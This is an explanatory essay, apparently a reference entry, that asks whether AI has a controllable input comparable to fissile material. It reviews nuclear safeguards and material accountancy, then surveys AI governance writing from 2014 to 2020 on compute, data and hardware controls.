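# The Search for an AI Counterpart to Fissile Material before 2023

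## What does fissile material do in nuclear control?

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon, chiefly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it, and it is hard to make, so governments trying to limit the spread of these weapons have long put much of their effort into tracking and restricting it. Between about 2014 and 2022, researchers worried about the risks of artificial intelligence asked whether AI had an equivalent input, one that every developer of a powerful system needs and that an outside authority could watch or withhold. The comparison has since become common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, some of which liken control of the chip supply to control of fissile material.

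The value of the comparison depends on what fissile material does in nuclear control, and its role is more complicated than the one-line summary of it.

### Why a bomb needs uranium or plutonium

A few kinds of very heavy atomic nuclei split when a neutron strikes them, releasing energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction grows by itself. Uranium-235 behaves this way. It is an isotope of uranium, a variant of the element with its own number of neutrons, and makes up only about 0.7% of the uranium in the ground. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Anyone who wants to build a bomb from uranium therefore has to raise the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment.

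Enrichment is hard because the two isotopes are chemically alike and differ in mass by little more than 1%, so a plant has to exploit that small difference over and over. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by pushing uranium gas through porous barriers. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under one roof, according to a passage by the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp reproduced in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). In 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

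Plutonium is another route. It hardly exists in nature, but uranium-238 turns into it inside a nuclear reactor after absorbing neutrons. The operator must then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. Since plutonium is a different element from uranium, ordinary chemistry can separate the two, but the used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding.

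Both routes to fissile material start from uranium and require specialized plants. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that getting the material is the hardest step toward a weapon, and that designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple.

### The reasoning of 1946

The idea of building a control system around fissile material goes back to the first months after the Second World War. A US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. They answered in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

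The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system and concluded that inspection alone could not work. Their main reason was political. As long as rival states each ran plants that they could readily convert to making bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that fear would tempt them to cheat too. Inspection was also technically difficult because peaceful and military programs follow the same course for much of the way. An inspector at a power reactor can see plutonium accumulating but cannot tell what the government means to do with it. A single diffusion plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments, and that much official suspicion between rival states would gradually undermine the arrangement. Inspectors also cannot search effectively for a type of plant they do not know about.

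The consultants were hopeful because uranium was the only substance in nature that could sustain a chain reaction. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, they wrote, protecting against its misuse would be vastly more difficult. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, could also yield bomb material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. Uranium had few commercial uses at the time, and rich deposits seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, so the places to watch were limited.

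The board's central proposal was therefore that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the enrichment plants and the plutonium-producing reactors. Anyone else who opened a mine, including a national government, would break the rules whatever their stated purpose, since "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal." Compliance would depend on physical things that outsiders can often observe, rather than on intentions, which they cannot.

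However, the board thought activities were worth controlling as well as the material. It classed as dangerous any activity that solved one of three problems: obtaining raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, and turning them into weapons. It held that outside control at any single point would not be reliable enough to be the sole safeguard. Barnard and colleagues also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. They thought enrichment plants would quite probably always be huge and power-hungry, but rightly cautioned that this was "not a law of nature."

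The board was more relaxed about small amounts. Laboratories could use radioactive tracers freely, and research reactors holding too little material for a bomb could stay under national control. The board also put some faith in "denaturing," or mixing fissile material with a substance that made it unsuitable for explosives but left it useful as fuel, though it conceded that a state with enough engineering skill could undo the mixing.

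### How safeguards work now

No such international owner was created. States kept their own mines and plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, became responsible for checking them. Nuclear control therefore relies heavily on inspection, which the 1946 board distrusted as a sole safeguard. The inspections are narrower than the board feared, because inspectors mostly check quantities of material.

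The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Coverage is wide but uneven. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency checked only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan that year, and only selected facilities in the five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers.

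A state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the designs of its facilities. Inspectors then visit to compare the reports with what is there. As Baker describes it, they count items, measure them with tape measures, tip cans to feel whether the weight is right, and send samples to laboratories. They also seal containers and install cameras to check whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. If nobody has, the earlier count still stands. Instruments can also detect the radiation that uranium and plutonium give off.

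Even false declarations have some value, because a detailed lie is easier to catch. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had bought large quantities of barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the intended use as acid filtration.

The IAEA (2022) uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should cause alarm. This is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are larger than the minimum amount that could explode. The agency also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one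 to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates influence how often inspectors need to check the material.

The core of the system is material accountancy, the keeping and checking of records of what a facility receives, holds and ships. It works like a bank reconciliation. The amount that ought to be on site, minus the amount actually measured there, is the "material unaccounted for," or MUF:

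MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A hypothetical reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000, and ships 950. It should have 250 kilograms on site at the end of the year but measures only 246, so 4 kilograms are unaccounted for.

In a store of intact fuel assemblies, where inspectors count whole objects, the gap between the material recorded and the material found should be zero, and any other result needs explaining. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, a gap is normal because every weighing and sample carries some error. The IAEA lists an expected uncertainty of 1% for closing the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, a benchmark set in the 1970s from operating experience. For the 1,000 kilograms passing through the invented plant, that is 10 kilograms, which is more than the significant quantity of 8 kilograms.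 The uncertainty would equal a significant quantity at a throughput of 800 kilograms.

The 1% is a standard deviation, a measure of typical error, so detecting a removal is harder than the simple comparison suggests. If inspectors raise the alarm only when MUF exceeds 20 kilograms, or two standard deviations, they keep false alarms to about one balance in forty. But if the errors follow a bell curve, removing 8 kilograms would set off that alarm only about 12% of the time.

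Balancing the material accounts more often makes a sudden loss easier to detect. If the same 1% held for a month's flow of some 83 kilograms, the uncertainty would fall below 1 kilogram, and a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would be clear. Someone who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still be within the margin of error. Adding the months together exposes these repeated losses when the errors are random, but is much less effective when an instrument consistently reads too high or too low. Seals and cameras matter because they cover losses that the accounts can miss.

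Accountancy's larger weakness is that it misses material nobody declared. According to Baker, the older safeguards system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and makes it easier to follow up tips from national intelligence services. Baker finds no known major failure where states have accepted the protocol, though there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violation.

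Controls on suppliers form the remaining layer. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Groups of exporting countries have added their own guidelines, including some for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Intelligence agencies watch the trade for purchases that could point to a weapons program.

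### Two skeptics

Kemp, who once advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, thinks this last layer has largely stopped working. His argument concerns the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or parts that export controls could stop. A plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, cost perhaps $20 million and be extremely hard to find. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that his evidence came from the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviews with technical directors in nearly a dozen countries. He dated the disappearance of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s.

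American officials had seen the problem early. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a declassified study in which the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a government contractor, judged that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. The company had some basis for this opinion, since its own team of no more than 15 people, drawing on a Soviet design, made rapid progress within 15 months, according to Kemp's account as relayed by the National Security Archive. In 1960 the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, tried to work with European allies to bring centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls.

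Not all of the case histories support Kemp's argument. Iraq began a secret centrifuge program in 1987 that floundered until several German engineers helped, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, and Iran and Libya bought old parts and blueprints from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. States that could in principle have built centrifuges alone sought help and parts abroad instead, which gave export controls something to intercept. Kemp accounts for part of this. He told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq could not do it well. He also does not want to abolish the controls. In Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he grants that they slow the spread of better centrifuges and hinder other routes to a bomb.

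His argument weakens the belief that outsiders can deny a determined state the means of production or reliably spot a small plant. The state would still need the material, since a centrifuge is useless without uranium.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on the case of biological weapons to object to applying the nuclear model elsewhere. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she traced the belief that biological weapons are easy to make partly to a way of thinking developed for nuclear weapons, where access to fissile material is the deciding factor. On that view, a weapon whose ingredients are easy to get must be easy to make. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, found that development was slow and expensive and rarely achieved the expected results, however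 much money was spent. According to the review *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by working alongside others who already have it and that written instructions do not fully convey. Civilian experience with the same organisms does not easily turn into weapons expertise either, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches.

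Her evidence is about biology and does not show that nuclear safeguards are misconceived. But the case of Iraq's German engineers suggests that know-how matters in the nuclear case too. Anyone looking for the "uranium" of another technology should take her warning seriously, because there may be no such material, and the real bottleneck may be something that cannot be sealed, such as know-how.

### A yardstick

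The nuclear record suggests six questions to ask about any proposed control point, meaning any input or production stage where an outside authority can observe, limit or deny an activity. The list is original to this reference, and no treaty or agency uses it in this form.

- Is the input necessary? Fissile material does best here, because physics offers no substitute.
- Is it scarce? Uranium ore is fairly widespread. The scarcity lies in the enriched or separated product, and it comes from the difficulty of the processing.
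- Is it detectable? Radiation gives the material away at close range, but a cafeteria-sized plant in an unknown building is another matter.
- Is it countable? Yes, in kilograms and against an agreed threshold, with an error that at a large plant can exceed the threshold.
- Is it deniable, in the sense that those who hold it can keep it from others? Less than it used to be, if Kemp is right.
- Is it separable from harmless use? Only in part. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator arranges them.

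Fissile material does not fully pass this test, so it would be odd to require an AI input to do so. Failing on necessity would be much worse than failing on separability. Inspectors can tolerate poor separability because they can set limits based on quantity and enrichment level. A few grams in an instrument do not matter, and reactor fuel would take months to turn into a weapon. But if bomb makers could use iron instead, even careful tracking of uranium would not stop them.

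### The inputs to AI

The AI systems discussed here are mostly machine-learning models. Their behavior comes from numbers that a computer adjusts as it works through examples, rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. Making such a model takes data, algorithms, talent and computing power.

Data are the examples a model learns from, such as text, images or records of games. Algorithms are the model's mathematical structure and the procedure for adjusting its numbers. Talent means the people who can get all this to work, along with any know-how they have that isn't in published papers. Compute is computing power and the hardware that supplies it. For large models, that hardware includes thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialized for machine learning calculations. Researchers measure the total computation in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal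 numbers.

A training run combines these inputs. The chips feed a batch of examples through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust each of the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for a very large number of batches. The final numbers are the model weights.

Unlike training, running the model leaves its weights fixed and uses them to compute an output from a user's input. A single answer needs only a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, although the total grows large when many people use the model. Running it requires no training data and little of the expertise that went into making it, so whoever has a copy of the weights needs only enough hardware to hold and run them.

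Plutonium in one bomb is not available for another, so each new weapon needs new material. An AI model's weights, by contrast, are a computer file that can be copied at almost no cost. An authority that withheld an input to training could therefore at most prevent or delay new models. To limit the use of an existing model, it would have to control the file or the hardware that runs it.

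## Why did early researchers think AI had no such material?

Most researchers who compared AI with nuclear weapons between 2014 and 2018 concluded that AI had nothing like uranium. They gave several reasons, often together: software can be copied freely, anyone can buy the hardware, too many people do the work, most uses are harmless, and nobody knows which input will matter most. These reasons concern different things. Free copying, for instance, makes a finished model hard to control but has little effect on how hard it was to make.

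Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading AI textbook, compared AI with nuclear technology in *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), an interview with the journal *Science*. He thought the two had much in common but differed in what there was to regulate. Unlimited energy and unlimited intelligence both seem wonderful until one thinks about the risks, he said in a passage quoted in Sophos News' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons*. But nuclear regulation deals with "objects and materials," whereas AI would be a great variety of software that nobody could yet describe. He said nobody would regulate the mathematics in either field, and he knew of no large movement to regulate AI, because nobody knew how to write the regulation.

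Russell's contrast compares an input to nuclear weapons, uranium, with the product of AI development, software. A closer analogy would match nuclear physics with algorithms, bombs with finished models, and uranium with whatever physical things a developer needs to train a model. His point is then an objection to a rule that lists forbidden programs, since nobody could have written the list, but a weaker objection to a rule about inputs. The consultants of 1946 could propose that an international authority own the uranium mines without describing every possible bomb. They did need to know that every bomb would contain uranium or something made from it, and in 2015 nobody could say the equivalent about AI.

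### Allen and Chan's "worst-case scenario"

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan made the most systematic comparison of the period in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center and written for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They scored four earlier technologies that had changed military power (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) on five traits: how destructive each could be, how much it cost, how complex it was, how far its military and civilian uses overlapped, and how difficult it was to spy on or monitor.

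Each trait affects a government's chances of control. A costly and complex technology has few owners. If it also has little civilian use, a government can restrict it tightly without hurting an industry. If outsiders can monitor it, rivals can check each other's promises. Nuclear weapons are extremely destructive but comparatively easy to control, because a program needs a great deal of money, rare skills and facilities that leave detectable traces. Malicious computer code is generally less destructive but harder to control.

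Allen and Chan rated AI high on destructive potential, on the overlap of military and civilian uses, and on the difficulty of monitoring. They rated its cost and complexity as varied but potentially low. Frontier research was expensive, but an organization could build useful capabilities for less than $1 million, and AI development left "few if any physical markers" for a foreign intelligence service to find. They concluded that AI could be a "worst-case scenario," as destructive as the worst of the earlier technologies and harder to monitor, though they acknowledged that precautions might change this profile.

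The low cost and the high destructiveness in that profile may belong to different systems. A team with $1 million in 2017 could adapt a published method to sort satellite photographs. The systems that Allen and Chan considered potentially catastrophic did not exist, and nobody knew what they would cost. Combining the two is a little like describing nuclear technology by the price of a hospital radiation source and the yield of a hydrogen bomb. However, the profile is fair for the nearer dangers they also had in mind, such as cheap autonomous weapons, for which a small budget might be enough.

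The remark about physical markers is also too broad. Large computing facilities draw power and give off heat, so they can be detected, but they lacked a *distinctive* marker. Instruments can identify enriched uranium by its radiation, whereas a data center training a model looks from outside much like one storing videos.

Allen and Chan listed four causes of AI's recent progress: growth in computing performance, larger datasets, better machine learning techniques and commercial investment. But in discussing treaties, they recommended that the US government study which *applications* of AI to restrict. They didn't ask whether a government could measure or withhold one of the four causes.

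### What copying does and does not settle

The argument about software is the most intuitive. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, illustrated it in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. He pointed out that an autonomous version would differ only in its software and would look the same from the outside. An inspector who counted drones could not tell which were autonomous. Horowitz also expected rivals to have trouble measuring each other's progress in AI, unlike progress in building an aircraft carrier, and therefore to assume the worst.

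His theory of how military innovations spread, however, gives great weight to the cost of hardware, and he noted that training an algorithm, especially a complex one, takes a lot of hardware, though running it afterwards does not. He therefore described two possible futures. If computing kept getting cheaper, countries that already had advanced technology companies would acquire AI quickly. If it remained too expensive for companies in most countries, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage.

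The second of these futures resembles the nuclear case in that outsiders can obtain the product only from those able to make it, or by stealing it. Horowitz did not make that comparison, since his subject was the balance of power rather than arms control. But his article contains both the standard reason for thinking AI uncontrollable and a condition under which that reason would not hold.

Part of the confusion came from the word "software." Someone who said that AI was "just software" could mean published methods, toolkits for building models, or trained models. Researchers described their methods in papers, and companies gave away toolkits, as Google did with TensorFlow in 2015. Both made it easier to start building a model, but neither came with the computers or data needed to finish. Copying a trained model was just as easy and removed the need to train one, but somebody had to release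 or steal the model first.

### Two gaming cards

If training had required scarce hardware, an authority might still have been able to control that hardware. In the mid-2010s, the evidence seemed to show that training did not require it. The best example was also the result that had persuaded many researchers to take up the method.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a model, later known as AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that the model had about 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million labeled images. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that had gone on sale in 2010 for about $500 each. The researchers' entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition combined several such models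 and had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The competition counted an answer as correct if any of five guesses was right.

Researchers had produced a leading result in the field with graphics cards that a student could buy in a shop. Gamers bought tens of millions of these cards a year, so an agency trying to account for them as the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for plutonium would have had to inspect private homes.

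Governments' earlier attempts to control computers had also been discouraging, and by 2015 few people would have cited them as a model. During the 1990s the United States repeatedly raised the speed above which a computer needed an export license, because ordinary machines kept reaching the limit. In 2000 Japan restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2 for fear that its processor could help guide a missile.

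A little arithmetic shows how much the AlexNet example proves. A GTX 580 could perform at most about 1.58 trillion operations a second, and six days contain 518,400 seconds. Two cards could therefore perform at most

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 518,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The real total was lower, because chips rarely reach their maximum speed. If a dangerous system needed only this much computation, controlling hardware would be hopeless, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many gamers. But if a dangerous system needed a million times as much, the same two cards would take about 16,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 120,000 cards, even if every card ran perfectly and never waited for the others. A supplier, and perhaps a government, could notice a purchase of that size.

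So the commodity argument depends on how much computation the most worrying systems would need, which nobody knew. The figure for AlexNet covered one useful system in one year. It could not show that later systems would need as little, and by 2018 the computation used by leading projects was rising steeply.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues' project made AI hardware look like a commodity, but they wanted more of it than they had. They split their network over two graphics cards because it did not fit on one. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and they expected better results simply from faster cards and bigger datasets.

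### Many developers, many uses

Horowitz thought AI resembled electricity or the internal combustion engine more than a missile, a submarine or a tank. It is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy. The same kind of image recognition can tag vacation photos or pick out objects in drone footage, as in Project Maven, a US military program. Companies had commercial reasons to develop such methods, so he thought it quite possible that the methods would spread fast. Singapore, South Korea, Israel, France and Australia were taking an interest, and he suggested that the competition might come to resemble the late nineteenth-century rivalry in steel and chemicals more than the race to the moon.

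Horowitz also allowed that some of the most important military systems, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, might have no civilian counterpart, which would make them hard to copy.

The number of countries involved is a weaker objection to control than it appears. The nuclear safeguards system covers about 190 states, and most of them pose no difficulty because they have little material to check. The difficulty depends on how many organizations can make the thing that causes concern. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum identified 45 projects in 30 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason across most subjects as people do. International inspectors already visit many more nuclear sites than that. But Baum could count only the projects he could find, so his total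 would not have included a small group working quietly on a few computers. Whether such a group could succeed depends on how much computation it would need.

Mixed use is a more serious problem, though nuclear controls also have to allow for it, which they do by limiting quantity and enrichment. Electricity has countless uses too, yet utilities meter it and will notice a customer who starts drawing as much as a small town. But a meter reading doesn't show whether the power goes to a hospital or a weapons plant. An authority that could measure a developer's computation would be in the same position as the 1946 consultants' inspector at a power reactor.

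Some analysts still make this argument. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, called it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap (NIPP 2026). It described AI as a general-purpose capability and said that states compete over its inputs: compute, chip factories and talent. AI's general-purpose nature is a good objection to a treaty that limits the number of AI systems, but it does not rule out counting inputs. Nuclear inspectors mostly weigh uranium and plutonium in civilian plants rather than count warheads.

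### Control without a material

Some researchers who accepted that AI had no counterpart to uranium still thought they could learn from the people and politics of nuclear history.

In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, Edward Moore Geist (2016) thought military competition could no longer be prevented, mainly because armed forces had been involved in AI research from early on. A campaign was then under way to ban autonomous weapons, and Geist replied that a ban would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI because they do not select or attack targets. He wanted AI and robotics researchers to build a "security culture" in which they would track developments in AI weapons and prepare for "Track II" diplomacy, the informal talks that private experts from rival countries hold when their governments cannot or will not negotiate. He hoped that formal arms control might follow.

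Matthijs Maas, then a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, compared AI with nuclear weapons at greater length in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). He granted that the two technologies differ in important ways and that compliance with a limit on AI would be harder to verify, but he drew three lessons from the nuclear record. Shared norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even when states could build it. Organized groups of experts can persuade governments to support arms control. Complicated military systems will sometimes fail in ways that no operator can foresee, so a promise to keep a human in charge gives less protection than it seems to.

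Maas had developed the last of these in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal accident" to mean a failure that is bound to happen in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Maas argued that AI systems would be prone to such accidents because they are opaque and often connected to other systems. The risk of these accidents is a reason for caution about deploying AI, but it has little to do with who can obtain it.

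His lesson about norms bears more directly on the search for a control point, because it suggests that the material may have mattered less than people assume. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. If Kemp is right about how easily states could build centrifuges, most states must have had reasons to abstain beyond a scarcity of material. But those norms grew up alongside safeguards that gave each state some evidence about its neighbors, and without that evidence states might have found restraint much harder. Such arrangements are also not permanent, and multiple nuclear arms control treaties have collapsed in recent years, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs.

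By 2018 verification had become a standard topic for people entering the field. That May, Remco Zwetsloot organized a two-week course at Yale University on arms control and arms races in AI. In *Syllabus*, the reading list that grew out of the course, Zwetsloot (2018) noted that cooperative arrangements often never emerge when nobody can observe whether the parties comply. Even when monitoring is technically possible, its costs may prevent cooperation or erode it. He included readings on nuclear weapons, cyber weapons, biotechnology and general-purpose technologies as possible analogies, without assuming that any one of them was right.

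### Proposals to limit the hardware

A few people had already suggested controlling computers. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) collected existing proposals for dealing with the danger that AGI might seriously harm humanity, which they thought could arise within twenty to a hundred years. They sorted the proposals into societal measures, external constraints on an AGI's behavior, and ways of designing an AGI to be internally safe. The societal measures included restricting hardware, for which they cited two writers.

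Anthony Berglas wanted to ban the production of more powerful processors. He believed computers would soon match the human brain in raw power, so he also wanted manufacturers to make new processors weaker and governments to have existing ones destroyed. This was consistent, because stopping new production achieves little if the hardware already in people's homes is enough for a dangerous AI. But it would have meant giving up most of modern computing, and it is difficult to imagine a government agreeing to that because of a risk that most AI researchers at the time considered remote.

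The other writer, who publishes as Gwern Branwen, started from chip factories. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) considered how someone might delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain on a computer. Emulation would take enormous computing power, which depended on Moore's law, the long-running trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every two years. Moore's law depended on a small number of advanced factories. These were so expensive and conspicuous that nobody could build one in secret, and states could regulate them.

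Branwen's proposal focused on chip factories, which are scarcer and easier to detect than graphics cards. But it has the same drawback as Berglas's. In 2012, the factories that might one day supply chips for a brain emulation also made chips for telephones, hospitals and banks. There was no separate class of AI chip to restrict, so a regulator who wanted to slow AI would have had to slow everything else that used chips. Restricting the factories would also have taken years to have an effect, since chips that people already owned would have kept working.

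Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many people to the subject, thought about hardware mainly in terms of how fast it improved. He judged that faster progress in hardware was probably bad for humanity as a whole, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and leave less time to learn how to control it. Powerful computers might also let developers succeed by trying huge numbers of possibilities, without understanding much about the system they had made. He also worried about a "hardware overhang," in which the world already has plenty of computing power when somebody discovers the right algorithm. Progress could then be very sudden, and controls on new hardware would fail because developers would already own what they needed. Bostrom did not propose a system for controlling chips.

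In an appendix of questions for further research, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others, suggested that it might help to monitor the inputs to AI, as inspectors already monitor fissile materials and chemical plants. It named computing hardware as the obvious candidate. Brundage and his colleagues knew of no major public effort to survey the world's computing resources. Such a survey could show who was likely to have advanced capabilities, and it would be useful groundwork if governments later wanted enforceable limits on how people used the hardware. They also asked whether manufacturers could build security features into AI hardware to restrict access or make its use easier to audit.

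They also noticed a change that weakened the standard objection. Makers had sold graphics cards to both gamers and AI researchers, but some newer hardware, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), was designed specifically for AI. If serious developers moved to specialized chips, a regulator could write rules for those chips without restricting game consoles. They raised this only as a research question in an appendix, and the main text gave much more space to other ways of preventing misuse.

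### Dafoe's list

Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford turned the question into a research program. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) wrote that the key inputs to AI progress were plausibly compute, talent, data, insight and money. For compute, he cited a paper that Tim Hwang had published earlier that year. He asked whether researchers could measure each input, find out how much of it each company and country held, and track how fast those amounts were changing.

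He also wanted a model of what he called the AI production function, a term from economics for the relation between a process's inputs and outputs. It would cover how far performance improves with more data, computation or training time, how quickly a newcomer can buy what it lacks, and how likely a crucial input is to increase suddenly, for example through an algorithmic breakthrough. Earlier writers had mostly guessed at these answers. Hardware controls would seem pointless if a clever idea could replace a great deal of computation and might seem promising if it could not, but these writers had little evidence either way.

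The agenda loosely connected these measurements to control. Dafoe asked what models existed for closing off AI research or "assets (like compute)," and what advantages and drawbacks each would have. He then listed conditions that make international cooperation more likely. AI looked worse than other fields on several of them, including how easily the parties could verify compliance and how much time they would have to react if one cheated. But he thought creative technical work might improve both.

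He drew on nuclear history to describe four possible international institutions, each stronger than the last. The first would set safety standards. The second would also check compliance and authorize sanctions, which is how he described the International Atomic Energy Agency. The third would enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control the dangerous materials directly, like the Atomic Development Authority, the international owner that the consultants of 1946 envisioned.

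Dafoe wrote that for AI, the last of these would mean a global development regime with a monopoly on the technology itself, sufficiently outside the control of the great powers. He did not name a material. Such a regime would demand far more than taking over some mines and plants, and he doubted that powerful states would readily give up so much. A more modest arrangement would have to control one of the inputs on his list. Money pays for the other four and is not specific to AI, so that left compute, talent, data and insight (which includes the ideas behind new algorithms).

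## Could data or algorithms have been the controlled input?

Outside the small group working on AI governance, data was the favorite candidate for the input that would decide who led in AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, helped popularize the idea. According to Gao and Wu's *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (2018), he told a forum in September 2018 that if data were the petroleum of the AI era, China would be Saudi Arabia.

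Lee made the case at length in his book *AI Superpowers*. As the economist Stephen Roach (2023) summarizes it, the United States led in discovery (expertise in algorithms), but China was about to overtake it through its strength in applications built on big data. War on the Rocks' *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020) reports that Chinese experts expected their country's large population and lax privacy controls to give it a lasting advantage.

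Lee was writing about competition rather than arms control. But if data worked like oil, it would also be a promising input to control, because outsiders could estimate each country's reserves and their holders could refuse to sell.

### Why data does not add up

In *Messier than Oil* (2020), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn asked whether China's access to data would help it build military AI faster than the United States. They concluded that comparing how much raw data each country produces could not answer the question.

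Their reason was that data is useful for particular tasks. Crude oil from different wells can go to the same refinery, but combining a billion payment records with a million chest X-rays does not help a drone recognize a tank. *The Geopolitics of Data*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the report, gives the example that traffic data from civilian cars would not help a self-driving tank cross a shell-pocked landscape.

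Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn thought the advantage in any one application went to the country that first stored, cleaned and labeled its data so that an algorithm could learn from it. According to another War on the Rocks article, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also disliked the oil comparison and preferred to think of data as mineral ore. That comparison brings data closer to uranium, whose scarcity also comes mostly from processing.

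The point about separate tasks holds up less well for large language models, which learn from text on every subject at once and can then do many different tasks. Pooling data therefore proved more valuable than it seemed in 2020. But the pool was largely text from the public web, which developers in any country could collect, rather than the commercial and surveillance records that were supposed to favor China. Roach adds that these models benefit from a free flow of ideas, which is a problem for a government that censors.

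### Copying defeats the accounts

Unlike oil, data is also non-rival, meaning that one party's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, so two countries can train models on the same photographs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) treats this as a main reason why data and algorithms are hard to control. A published dataset is also as easy to copy as a file of model weights.

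Non-rival data can still be private. If a hospital keeps its scans on a locked server, nobody else can train on them. But this protection ends once a copy leaks, and the hospital might never find out about the leak.

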